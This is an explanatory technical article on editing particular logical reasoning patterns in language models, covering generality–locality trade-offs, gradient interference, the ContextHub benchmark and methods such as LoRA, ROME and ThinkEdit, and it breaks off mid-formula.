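# Editing specific reasoning patterns in large language models: generality, locality and shared circuits

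## What it means to edit a reasoning pattern

Reasoning editing means changing how a large language model handles one pattern of inference while leaving its other behaviour as it was. Suppose a model accepts that a certain disease always produces a certain symptom, but fails to conclude that a patient without the symptom does not have the disease. A good edit corrects this inference for every disease, and for arguments of the same form on any other subject, without changing the inferences the model already gets right. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) named and formally defined the task in *Reforming the Mechanism*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, adapting it from earlier work on editing single facts. They attribute its difficulty to shared circuits inside the model, claiming that the more circuitry two patterns share, the more an edit to one disturbs the other.

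### Weights, gradients and circuits

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the parts after it. Training sets the weights. For each example, the training program measures how far the model's prediction is from the desired one (the loss) and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next example. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller set of new examples. A reasoning edit can be a very short run of fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues typically update the weights ten times on a single problem. Because the same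 weights serve many skills, nothing in the procedure confines the change to one skill.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one (a head might connect "not" with the statement it negates), and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because every component reads from this stream and writes to it, a head in layer 3 can affect an MLP block in layer 20 directly, without going through the layers between them. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one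 that reads its output.

A circuit is the small part of this graph that contributes most to a given behaviour. *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, a paper on improving mathematical reasoning, notes that fine-tuning often improves a model by strengthening circuits it already has. Lei and colleagues traced circuits for two logical patterns. Different sets of problems with the first pattern produced much the same circuit, with some discrepancies around one attention head in layer 23 and a cluster of MLP blocks in layers 21 to 23. The second pattern's circuit overlapped only a little with the first, mostly in those MLP blocks. The circuit found depends on the tracing method and on a cut-off that the researcher chooses. Lei and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges in their interference tests.

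### The form of an argument

Lei and colleagues restrict themselves to propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", so that they can say exactly when two arguments have the same form. Each problem gives the model a set of premises P, which it must take as true, and a goal G to label. The correct label is True if P entails G, meaning that G holds in every situation where all the premises hold. It is False if P entails not-G, and N/A if P entails neither.

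A reasoning pattern π is a problem template whose premises and goal are written with placeholders that have no meaning of their own. A substitution σ replaces each placeholder with a concrete statement, producing an instance π(σ). Two problems share a pattern exactly when they are instances of the same template.

One example of a reasoning pattern is modus tollens, the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Denying the antecedent is a similar but fallacious inference from "if A then B" and "not A" to "not B".

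| | Modus tollens | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|
| Template | If A then B. Not B. Is A true? | If A then B. Not A. Is B true? |
| Medicine | If the patient has a brain aneurysm, the scan shows bleeding. The scan shows no bleeding. Does the patient have an aneurysm? | If the patient has a brain aneurysm, the scan shows bleeding. The patient has no aneurysm. Does the scan show bleeding? |
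| Geography | If strong erosion has shaped the land, it has steep mountains. It has no steep mountains. Has strong erosion shaped it? | If strong erosion has shaped the land, it has steep mountains. Strong erosion has not shaped it. Does it have steep mountains? |
| Correct label | False | N/A |

In the right-hand column, the answer is undetermined because something else could have caused the bleeding or raised the mountains. (The medical premise is assumed for the exercise and is not clinical advice.) Editing is difficult because the wording barely differs between the columns. An edit that only made the model more likely to answer False after a denial would correct its answers in the left column but introduce errors in the right.

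Lei and colleagues give a subtler medical example. The premise is that an aneurysm shows up on the scan as bleeding or swelling. A model that concludes "no aneurysm" from "no bleeding" seems to be applying modus tollens, but that inference would also require ruling out swelling, so the correct label is N/A.

### What an edit must achieve

Write f for the model before the edit and f′ for the model after it. The editor starts from a revision set D of concrete problems, each with the model's original answer and the desired label y*. Lei and colleagues then impose three requirements:

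- *Edit success*: f′(x) = y* for every problem x in D.
- *Generality*: if a problem in D is an instance of the pattern π, then f′(π(σ)) = y* for every substitution σ.
- *Locality*: f′(x) = f(x) for every problem x in C, where C contains all the problems that f already answered correctly.

Generality can require the same label for every instance of a pattern because the form of the problem determines the answer, as long as different placeholders are filled with independent statements. Locality is weaker than it sounds because it protects only correct answers, so the edit may change the model's mistakes on other patterns in any way. Lei and colleagues say they also aim to preserve factual knowledge, but C contains only logic problems, so an edited model could meet all three conditions and still lose facts such as the capital of France.

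"Reasoning" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. The prompt tells the model to answer only with True, False or N/A, so the edit acts on an inference that the model makes without writing out any steps.

### From facts to rules

The three requirements come almost unchanged from work on editing facts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists them as efficacy, generalization and locality. In that work, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object (France, capital, Paris), and an edit replaces the object. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a second network to convert the gradient from a correction into a change of weights, an idea later used in MEND. ROME (2022) instead located the layer that mattered most for recalling a fact and changed the weights there. MEMIT extended this to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit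 (2024) constrained the update to protect other knowledge. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) describes a trade-off between generality and locality even for facts, and plots one against the other for various editors and models, averaged over three factual benchmarks.

Ye and colleagues give a good example of an edit that generalizes wrongly, tying the new answer to the subject's name more or less regardless of the question. They used MEMIT to change one fact about a subject, then asked about a different relation of the same subject. The new answer beat the correct one in 70 to 75% of cases, depending on the model, compared with only 18 to 21% when they kept the relation and changed the subject.

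They think this happens because the edit specifies only the answer to the edited example. Infinitely many models can fit that example perfectly and differ on every other prompt, and which one results depends on the starting weights, the layers edited and the optimisation method. The same problem arises with rules. A model fine-tuned on the geographical instance of modus tollens until it answers False may have learned to reject the antecedent whenever the consequent fails, to answer False to questions about erosion, or to answer False to almost anything. Its answer to the training example would be the same in each case.

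Ye and colleagues edited facts in recent chat models and questioned the models in ordinary conversation. The models often combined the new fact with others fluently, and this worked better in models with stronger general abilities. Reasoning edits probably can't benefit in the same way, because they are meant to repair the ability to combine statements.

An inference rule is also harder to edit than a fact in other ways. A fact has a subject whose name appears in nearly every question about it, and methods like ROME use that name to target the edit. Modus tollens has no subject, and its instances need not share any content words. There is also little reason to expect a rule to be stored in one place. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula,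 a description in words and a numerical instance. They corrupted the tokens that named the rule, then restored one layer at a time to see where the right answer came back. In GPT-J-6B, layers 2 to 4 mattered most for formulas and descriptions, and layers 13 to 15 for instances. Three other models showed a similar division. Editing the two groups of layers separately scored about 50 percentage points higher on average than the strongest rival method for consistency across the three forms.

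These rules have specific content, such as the formula for the geometric mean, so the finding applies to modus tollens only by analogy. But research on factual editing suggests something similar. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues found that methods that edit one or a few layers can update an isolated fact without properly integrating it into the pathways the model uses for multi-step inference.

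### The ContextHub benchmark

Testing generality requires many problems with the same form but different content. Lei and colleagues take theirs from ContextHub, which Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built in *Disentangling Logic* to separate a model's grasp of logic from its grasp of the text. A program first generates logic templates as trees, whose depth sets the difficulty. The task in deductive templates is to reach a conclusion from given premises, while in abductive templates it is to determine whether a premise is true from an observed outcome, though the label still depends on strict entailment.

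Hua and colleagues then had the language model Claude 3 Opus turn each template into ordinary prose in 11 domains drawn from Wikipedia's categories, including health, geography, and religion. They left out history because a model could answer history questions from memory. A twelfth, "abstract" domain replaces the statements with random strings of letters. With five variations per domain, each template has 60 instances. For the version published at ACL, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had five annotators review samples over four rounds. In a final sample of 220 questions, all those at the three easier levels matched their templates, as did 96% of those at the hardest level.

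The mountain example above is adapted from one of the problems. In the original, land that has undergone uplift *or* powerful erosion will have tall, steep mountains, the area has none, and the question is whether erosion shaped it. The answer is again False, by modus tollens. But the "or" makes this a different template, and Lei and colleagues treat each template as a distinct reasoning pattern. Their patterns are therefore more specific than the rules in a logic textbook, and two of them can require the same key inference.

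Lei and colleagues report 360 samples at Level 1, 600 at Level 2 and 2,880 at Level 3, but these labels may be wrong. At 60 instances per template, the first two figures correspond to 6 and 10 templates, which are the numbers of abductive and deductive templates at the easiest level of ContextHub. The original ContextHub paper also attaches the 600 to level 2, apparently by mistake. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 in Lei and colleagues' results may therefore change the direction of inference but not its depth. If so, Level 1 contains only six patterns, or fifteen pairs to compare. The third figure implies 48 templates, whereas Hua and colleagues describe 40 of each type at every harder level.

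### Why edit one pattern at a time?

On a subset of ContextHub, the models Lei and colleagues tested scored about 10% lower on average when they had to draw an inference than when they only had to recall a premise from the text. The usual remedies are fine-tuning on large collections of reasoning problems, reinforcement learning and elaborate prompting, all of which treat reasoning as one general skill. Lei and colleagues object that such training requires a great deal of human annotation and computing power, some of which goes to inferences the model already handles well. Newer methods correct individual steps, but they rely on the model to check its own work, which helps little if it never mastered the pattern.

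This is reasonable as a point about efficiency, but it is untested. The experiments compare Lei and colleagues' method with other editors and a technique for making networks more modular, but not with broad training.

The case also depends on reasoning dividing into patterns that can be altered separately. Lei and colleagues cite studies that trace propositional and syllogistic reasoning to particular circuits. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) offers some independent support. It reduced a model's tendency to cut its reasoning short by changing 0.2% of the parameters, in selected attention heads, and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose. But the length of an argument is a much coarser property than its logical form, so being able to adjust length separately is weak evidence that logical form can be adjusted separately too.

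Results on ContextHub give some reason to doubt that a logical template is the unit in which a model reasons. Hua and colleagues held the logic fixed and found that the domain had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Models generally did best on problems about people and worst on mathematics and philosophy, and the smaller models tended to rely on contextual cues. Lei and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. If such a model's success with a template depends on the domain, what the editor counts as one pattern could be several patterns that each need a separate edit.

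## How generality and locality are measured, and why they conflict

The definitions of generality and locality cover every instance of every pattern, and no experiment can check them all. Lei and colleagues therefore score each edit on the problems in ContextHub and report both measures as percentages. In practice the two conflict, because a stronger edit carries over to more instances of its own pattern but also breaks more correct answers elsewhere.

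### The two formulas

Each edit trains the model on one instance of a pattern π and produces an edited model f′. Generality is the accuracy of f′ on the pattern's other instances:

Generality = average over σ of 1[f′(π(σ)) = y*]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it doesn't, and y* is the correct label. The printed formula for locality makes the same calculation for the other patterns π′:

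Locality = average over π′ ≠ π and σ of 1[f′(π′(σ)) = y*]

Lei and colleagues then average both scores over many edits.

In the invented case below, an editor trains a model on the first of four modus tollens problems, then tests it on the other three and on five problems that involve denying the antecedent.

| Problem | Correct label | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens 1 (edited) | False | N/A | False |
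| Modus tollens 2 | False | N/A | False |
| Modus tollens 3 | False | True | N/A |
| Modus tollens 4 | False | False | False |
| Denying the antecedent 1 | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| Denying the antecedent 2 | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| Denying the antecedent 3 | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| Denying the antecedent 4 | N/A | N/A | False |
| Denying the antecedent 5 | N/A | True | N/A |

The edited model gets two of the three remaining modus tollens problems right, so generality is 67%. It also gets four of the five other problems right, so the locality formula gives 80%. The edit broke one correct answer and fixed one wrong one, so the unedited model would also have scored 80%. But the definition of locality counts only the four answers that were correct before the edit. Three of those are still correct, so locality by the definition is 75%.

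The published scores indicate that Lei and colleagues followed their definition rather than their formula. The unedited Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 61% of problems correctly at Level 1, 53% at Level 2 and 45% at Level 3. After editing, their own method and most of its rivals had locality scores between 85 and 95%. Ten updates on a single problem could hardly have doubled a model's accuracy on every other pattern. The results table also marks locality as not applicable to the unedited model, whereas plain accuracy would apply to it perfectly well. Both facts make sense if the score counts only problems that the model had got right before. (They would also make sense if it counted how many answers stayed the same, right or wrong, which would be 60% in the example, but that contradicts the definition.)

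An editor that does nothing gets 100% for locality, and its generality equals the accuracy of the unedited model. A generality score of 65% may therefore be a large improvement or almost none, depending on that accuracy. An editor that makes the model answer False to everything gets 100% for generality on modus tollens, but the model loses every correct answer elsewhere that wasn't False.

Locality also protects lucky guesses. The three labels are equally common, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy, not far below the model's 45% at Level 3. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, it would know about 18% of the answers and guess another 27% correctly. Real models' guesses are systematically biased rather than random, but the calculation suggests that many of the correct answers locality protects at that level may not come from competent reasoning.

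### What happens at higher learning rates

The training program multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, η, to set how far the weights move. When Lei and colleagues raised the edit's learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ in a preliminary study, generality rose and locality fell.

A simple approximation explains why both scores respond to the same setting. Let L_j be the loss on problem j, and g_j its gradient. One training step on problem i changes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − ηg_i. The loss on problem j then changes by about

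L_j(θ′) − L_j(θ) ≈ −η g_i·g_j + ½η² g_iᵀH_j g_i

The dot product g_i·g_j is the sum of the weight-by-weight products of the two gradients. It is positive if the gradients for the two problems mostly push the weights in the same direction, and negative if they mostly push them in opposite directions. H_j describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

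*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer as a positive dot product, where learning one example improves performance on the other, and interference as a negative one, where it harms performance. In reasoning editing, "interference" is broader and covers any change in accuracy on another pattern. Generality requires a large positive product between instances of the same pattern. For locality, a product near zero between patterns is safest, although a positive one would not harm an answer that is already correct.

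The product is the same in both directions, so with equal learning rates, training on i lowers or raises the loss on j, to a first approximation, as much as training on j does for i. The effects on answers can still differ, because the same change in loss may flip one answer and leave another unchanged.

Suppose a model has two adjustable weights. Raising the first makes it more likely to answer False whenever a premise denies something. Raising the second does so only when a premise denies the "then" part of a conditional. The loss gradient for the modus tollens problem being edited is (−2, −1), so raising either weight lowers the loss. A second modus tollens problem has the gradient (−1, −2), and the dot product of the two is 2 + 2 = 4. A problem that denies the antecedent has the gradient (0.5, 0), because raising the first weight pushes the model towards False when the right answer is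 N/A. The dot product of this gradient and the edited problem's gradient is −1.

With η = 0.1, the training step raises the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. Ignoring curvature, the loss falls by 0.4 on the second modus tollens problem and rises by 0.1 on the other pattern. In the table, the loss also has a curvature of 2 in every direction, which adds 5η² to each change in loss. The table also includes a problem whose loss is already at its minimum, so its gradient is zero.

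| Change in loss on | Dot product | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another modus tollens problem | 4 | −0.35 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| A problem that involves denying the antecedent | −1 | +0.15 | +0.40 | +1.20 |
| A problem at its minimum loss | 0 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.80 |

Raising the learning rate fourfold slightly more than doubles the benefit but makes the harm eight times as large. Above 0.4, the benefit starts to shrink.

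In this example, the edit could have avoided the conflict by moving only the second weight. That would still have helped with the other modus tollens problem and, to a first approximation, left the other pattern unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent moves the first weight more because that lowers the loss on the edited problem fastest, and that loss doesn't penalise changes to the other pattern.

### How good is the approximation?

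Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use the first term of the formula to estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions. They add up the dot products over all the training steps that used the example. For 100 test images of handwritten digits, they found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss. The test was favourable because the network had only 240,000 weights and they had chosen low learning rates to keep training stable. They note that the formula needs adjusting for optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and is the usual choice for language models.

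Curvature probably matters more for locality than for generality. When a model gives a correct answer with high confidence, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so the dot product is too, and most of the damage comes from the curvature term. *PLATE* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method to limit forgetting, makes this argument for well-trained models in general. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) derives an upper limit on forgetting that depends on the largest curvature of the old task's loss and grows with the square of the distance the weights move. This limit is likely to be loose in models with many weights. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, however, the dot product may matter as much as the curvature, because a 3-billion-parameter model with 45% accuracy on three-way questions probably isn't confident about many of its correct answers.

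Whether a rise in loss produces a wrong answer also depends on the model's confidence. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. In the table, the loss on the problem from the other pattern rises by 0.15 at the lowest learning rate. If p was 0.9, it falls to 0.77 and the answer stays correct. If p was 0.4, it falls to 0.34, and another label may overtake it. At the highest rate, even the confident answer becomes wrong, because p falls from 0.9 to 0.27 and one of the other two labels must be more likely. Locality can therefore stay steady over a range of learning rates, even as the losses rise, and then drop quickly at higher rates.

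Gradients of unrelated tasks seem to be nearly perpendicular in all but the smallest language models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed an artificial task into ordinary training text and measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1) between the task's gradient and the gradient of the rest of the text. On the neurons studied, the similarity averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters, with wide variation, and less than 0.0001 in one with a billion. This is encouraging for locality in general, but two logic puzzles with nearly the same wording and the same three possible answers are much more alike than a puzzle and a web page, so their gradients are less likely to be perpendicular.

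An edit to shared weights can either help or harm. Riemer and colleagues point out that weight sharing raises the potential for both transfer and interference, and that the direction of the gradients determines which occurs. *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (2024) accordingly compares tasks by how much the parts of the model they use overlap, which corresponds to circuit overlap, and by how well their gradients align within those parts.

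### How much locality does a gain in generality cost?

Raising the learning rate increases both effects, but research on ordinary fine-tuning shows that the same gain can come with very different amounts of forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and compared two settings. The setting with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. Across their experiments, higher learning rates improved performance on the new task only up to a point, while forgetting kept increasing. The two-weight example shows the same pattern, though their training runs lasted two passes through a dataset rather than ten steps on one problem.

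A low learning rate may cause less damage just because the model has learned less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, controlled for this by comparing four 1-billion-parameter models at the same training loss. Those trained at higher rates still did worse on six tests of general ability. To find out why, they took individual training steps in one model and checked the loss and internal representations at points between the old weights and the new. The representations drifted roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss improved by less and less. Several short steps therefore achieved the same improvement with less drift than one long one.

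Lei and colleagues' study of learning rates doesn't separate these explanations. If they used their standard ten steps throughout, the edits at 10⁻⁵ may have been unfinished, which would lower generality and raise locality at the same time. Running each edit to the same loss on the edited problem would show how much of the conflict a lower learning rate could avoid.

However, a lower learning rate isn't always safer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B-Base lost more of its other abilities at the lower of two rates. After one pass through a set of reasoning data, its instruction-following score fell from 64% to 54% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but to 41% at 10⁻⁵. A second pass at the lower rate closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two runs on competition mathematics, but raised the instruction-following score by only one point. *Self-Preservation in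 Language Models* (2026) also found that the learning rate affected which abilities declined and how badly, and that these effects depended on the model and the new task. Its experiments don't establish a rate that is safe for every model.

The training method matters too. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) includes tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model in Lei and colleagues' main experiments. Standard fine-tuning gave the best results on the target tasks but severely damaged general performance. Anchored Learning, which restrains each stage of training with a moving reference point, kept general performance close to the original and still achieved large gains on the target tasks.

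The conflict between generality and locality makes it hard to compare editors fairly. Lei and colleagues gave each editor its "optimal" learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the best rate depends on how much weight generality and locality each get. Joshi and colleagues use two explicit rules. Under the first, they choose the setting with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older abilities. Under the second, they set a limit on forgetting and choose the setting with the largest gain within it. The choice of rule could change which of two editors ranks higher, so plotting generality against locality over the whole range of learning rates is more informative. Lei and colleagues do this for the model with and without their circuit reshaping, and the reshaped model has the better trade-off, but their plot doesn't include the rival editors.

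## Methods that change the weights behind one reasoning behaviour

The learning rate sets how far an edit moves the weights. An editor can also choose which weights to move and in which directions. LoRA and ROME start from a corrected example, such as a modus tollens problem with the label False. ThinkEdit and *Constructive Circuit Amplification* instead compare good and bad reasoning by the same model, look for the components behind the difference, and change only those. Lei and colleagues tested LoRA and ROME on logical patterns, and the table gives their tests for side effects. Experiments with the other two methods used mathematics that the model works out in writing.

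| Method | What it locates | What it changes | Share of the model | Tests for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Nothing | Any matrices the editor chooses | Depends on the choice | Other logical patterns |
| ROME | One middle layer | One matrix in that layer's MLP block | About 0.7% of the weights in a 3-billion-parameter model | Other logical patterns |
| ThinkEdit | Attention heads that push towards short reasoning | Those heads' output weights | 0.2% of the weights | None outside mathematics |
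| Constructive Circuit Amplification | Heads and MLP neurons that favour the right next word | Those heads and neurons | 0.17 to 1.59% of components | General knowledge and truthfulness |

### LoRA

LoRA (2022), or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. Most of a transformer's weights belong to large matrices that multiply the vectors passing through the model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix W independently. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

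W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, while B and A at rank 16 have 65,536 between them, or 1.6% as many. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. After training, one can add BA to W permanently. This alters nearly every weight in W a little, even though LoRA restricts the form of the change.

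For an input vector x, the new output is Wx + B(Ax). At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the edit adds b to the output in proportion to the dot product a·x. The vector a determines which inputs trigger the change, and b determines what the change is. Any input that points partly along a triggers the change, whichever reasoning pattern it comes from. A higher rank adds more pairs of a and b.

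One might hope that such a restricted update would at least disturb other patterns less, but the first training step gives little reason to expect this. Let G_i be the gradient of the loss on problem i with respect to W. Since B starts at zero, only B moves in the first step, by −ηG_iAᵀ, and W′ changes by −ηG_iAᵀA. The loss on another problem j then changes by about

−η (G_iAᵀ)·(G_jAᵀ)

This is the dot product from the previous section, except that Aᵀ now multiplies both gradients. Because A is random, the result is on average proportional to the ordinary dot product. Benefits to the same pattern and harm to other patterns therefore shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays about the same. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, ignores curvature, and covers only the start of training, because A starts to change at the second step.

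Lei and colleagues use LoRA for their ten-step edits on a single instance, but they don't report the rank or which matrices they adapted. Both matter for side effects, because an update to every layer can disturb more circuits than an update to a few. For comparison, *Constructive Circuit Amplification* includes a rank-16 LoRA baseline that adapts the attention and MLP parts of every layer and trains on hundreds or thousands of problems rather than one.

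### ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues used a corrupt-and-restore test to choose where ROME should edit a fact. They found that the middle-layer MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. Wang and colleagues later applied the same test to rules.

ROME treats one of these MLP blocks as a store of keys and values. The block's first stage turns a token's vector into a list of activations, the key k. A matrix W then turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. To change the capital of France, the editor records the key k* that the model produces at the token "France", averaged over several contexts. Gradient descent then finds a value v* that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, the editor changes W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible:

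W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C summarises how often different keys occur together in a sample of ordinary text. The update has the same form as rank-1 LoRA, but ROME calculates the triggering vector from the key instead of learning it.

Any other key k receives a fraction of the full change, equal to k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Suppose keys have only two features, one active in most text and one active mainly for France. Let k* be (1, 1), and let C be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, because the first feature is more common. A key with only the common feature, (1, 0), gets 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the change, while a key with only the France feature, (0, 1), gets 1/1.25 = 80%. The edit therefore carries over well to other questions about France and affects unrelated text much less.

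The formula works best when all the prompts that should change share a distinctive key, but a logic problem has no subject's name to provide one. If the editor uses the key at a content word such as "erosion", instances of the same pattern from medicine may barely trigger the edit. The key at the end of the prompt is available in every instance, but it would work only if the model had already represented the form of the argument by the edited layer. Lei and colleagues end every logic problem with the same instruction about the three labels, so other patterns may have similar keys there. They adapted ROME to logic problems but don't explain which token they used.

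### LoRA and ROME on logic problems

ROME was much less successful than the other editors at correcting the instance used for the edit. Lei and colleagues argue that reasoning is spread over many components, so changing MLP weights in the middle of the model isn't enough. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues found that rules depend on two separate groups of layers.

The way ROME works also offers some support. ROME searches for a value, v*, that gives the desired answer when it replaces the original value at one token in one layer. If the edited model still gets the training example wrong, the search probably found no such value. Perhaps none exists because the answer also depends on other layers and tokens, but the editor may instead have chosen an unsuitable token or layer, or stopped the search too early.

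The generality and locality scores fit the explanation less well. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the smaller Gemma-3-1B-IT. Each template in the date test is a type of calendar question, such as the date after Christmas Eve in a given year.

| Model and test | Accuracy before editing | Generality, LoRA | Generality, ROME | Locality, LoRA | Locality, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
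| Qwen, Level 1 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 84.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen, Level 2 | 53.2 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Qwen, Level 3 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 92.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen, dates | 41.5 | 44.2 | 49.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| Gemma, Level 1 | 47.1 | 64.8 | 57.3 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| Gemma, Level 2 | 46.9 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemma, Level 3 | 55.3 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 87.0 | 88.0 |

In Qwen, ROME scored higher than LoRA on both measures in every test, although the differences in generality at Levels 1 and 3 are within the reported variation between runs. ROME raised accuracy on other instances by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 5 for LoRA, or under 3 on dates. This is unexpected because ROME often failed on the example it was given, and an editor that does so should change the model little. LoRA may have learned the wording of its single example, which would give high edit success and little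 generality. In Gemma, however, LoRA generalised better than ROME at two of the three levels.

Like ROME, AlphaEdit in its standard form changes only MLP weights, but it does so in several layers, and its edit success was about as high as that of the other methods. If Lei and colleagues kept this design, changing MLP weights can be enough to correct an example, and ROME's problem may be that it edits only one layer. One could check this by applying LoRA to ROME's matrix alone, then to the corresponding matrices in several layers, and comparing edit success.

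LoRA's small gains in Qwen may partly reflect how Lei and colleagues average the results. Their printed formula for generality includes edits on instances that the model already answers correctly, which would be about 61% of the edits at Level 1. Training on a correct answer probably changes little. If it changed nothing, the gains from the remaining edits would be about 8 to 11 points across the three levels. In Gemma, the average gain is large even without this adjustment, at nearly 18 points at Level 1, but about a quarter of the model's correct answers on other patterns became wrong.

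### ThinkEdit

Sun and colleagues edited reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on very short chains was well below average (by about 20% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark), even though one would expect short chains to go with easy problems and high accuracy. Their method, ThinkEdit, tries to correct this in four steps.

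1. Sun and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. They kept those with chains of more than 1,000 tokens and those with fewer than 100.

2. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the long chains and again over those of the short ones. The difference, v = (long average) − (short average), is the reasoning-length direction. Scaling it to length 1 gives v̂.

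3. They calculated what each attention head adds to the residual stream on average during short chains, and took the dot product with −v̂. A high score means that the head pushes towards short reasoning. The highest-scoring heads, about 4% of the total, were mostly in the middle layers.

4. They removed the direction from what these heads can write. If W is the matrix that produces a head's output, the edit is

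W′ = (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)W

The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, and v̂v̂ᵀ extracts the part of the vector that lies along v̂. If v̂ pointed along the first of two coordinates, the edit would turn outputs of (−3, 2) and (3, 2) both into (0, 2), so the head could no longer shorten or lengthen reasoning. Since the selected heads mostly push towards short reasoning, the edit should make reasoning chains longer overall.

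To check that the direction affects reasoning length before editing any weights, the researchers added multiples of v to the residual stream while the model was running. Adding v made the reasoning longer in all three models, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter and less accurate. With the longer reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model but fell by about 10 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

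Sun and colleagues report that the final version of the edit raised accuracy by 6.39% on short reasoning outputs and by 3.34% overall. The overall gain is very uneven. In their main results for three models on five tests, the average gain is 2.9 points, but the median is only 0.8. About half of the total gain comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the elementary mathematics test, where accuracy rose from 68.5% to 90.7%. Sun and colleagues found that the unedited version of this model sometimes did not follow the multiple-choice format, so some of the improvement came from following instructions better.

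The result for short outputs should also be read cautiously, because the shortest answers before and after the edit may belong to different problems. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the shortest 5% of answers to 500 MATH problems rose from 82.0% to 95.6%. The average length of these answers rose from 160 to 373 tokens, so some problems that had very short answers before the edit may no longer be in the group. Comparing the same problems before and after the edit would avoid this.

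Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy that adds the word "Wait" whenever a chain ends before 500 tokens. This made the reasoning longer but hardly improved accuracy, so the benefit of ThinkEdit doesn't come only from producing more text. They report that ThinkEdit changed the total length of reasoning by a net −0.27% across models and tests, but difficult problems with very long answers dominate that figure. On GSM8K, the average chain grew by 47 to 55%, depending on the model.

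All five tests are mathematical, so the experiments can't show whether the edit affected factual knowledge, ordinary conversation or other kinds of reasoning. Sun and colleagues also don't count how many previously correct answers became wrong, so they have no equivalent measure of locality.

ThinkEdit changes a general reasoning behaviour, the length of the chain, rather than a rule of inference. A model that writes longer chains may detect that it has misapplied modus tollens, but the mistake may also remain.

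A later method from the same group treats such habits as adjustable in both directions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, give each attention head or MLP neuron its own rank-one update,

ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ

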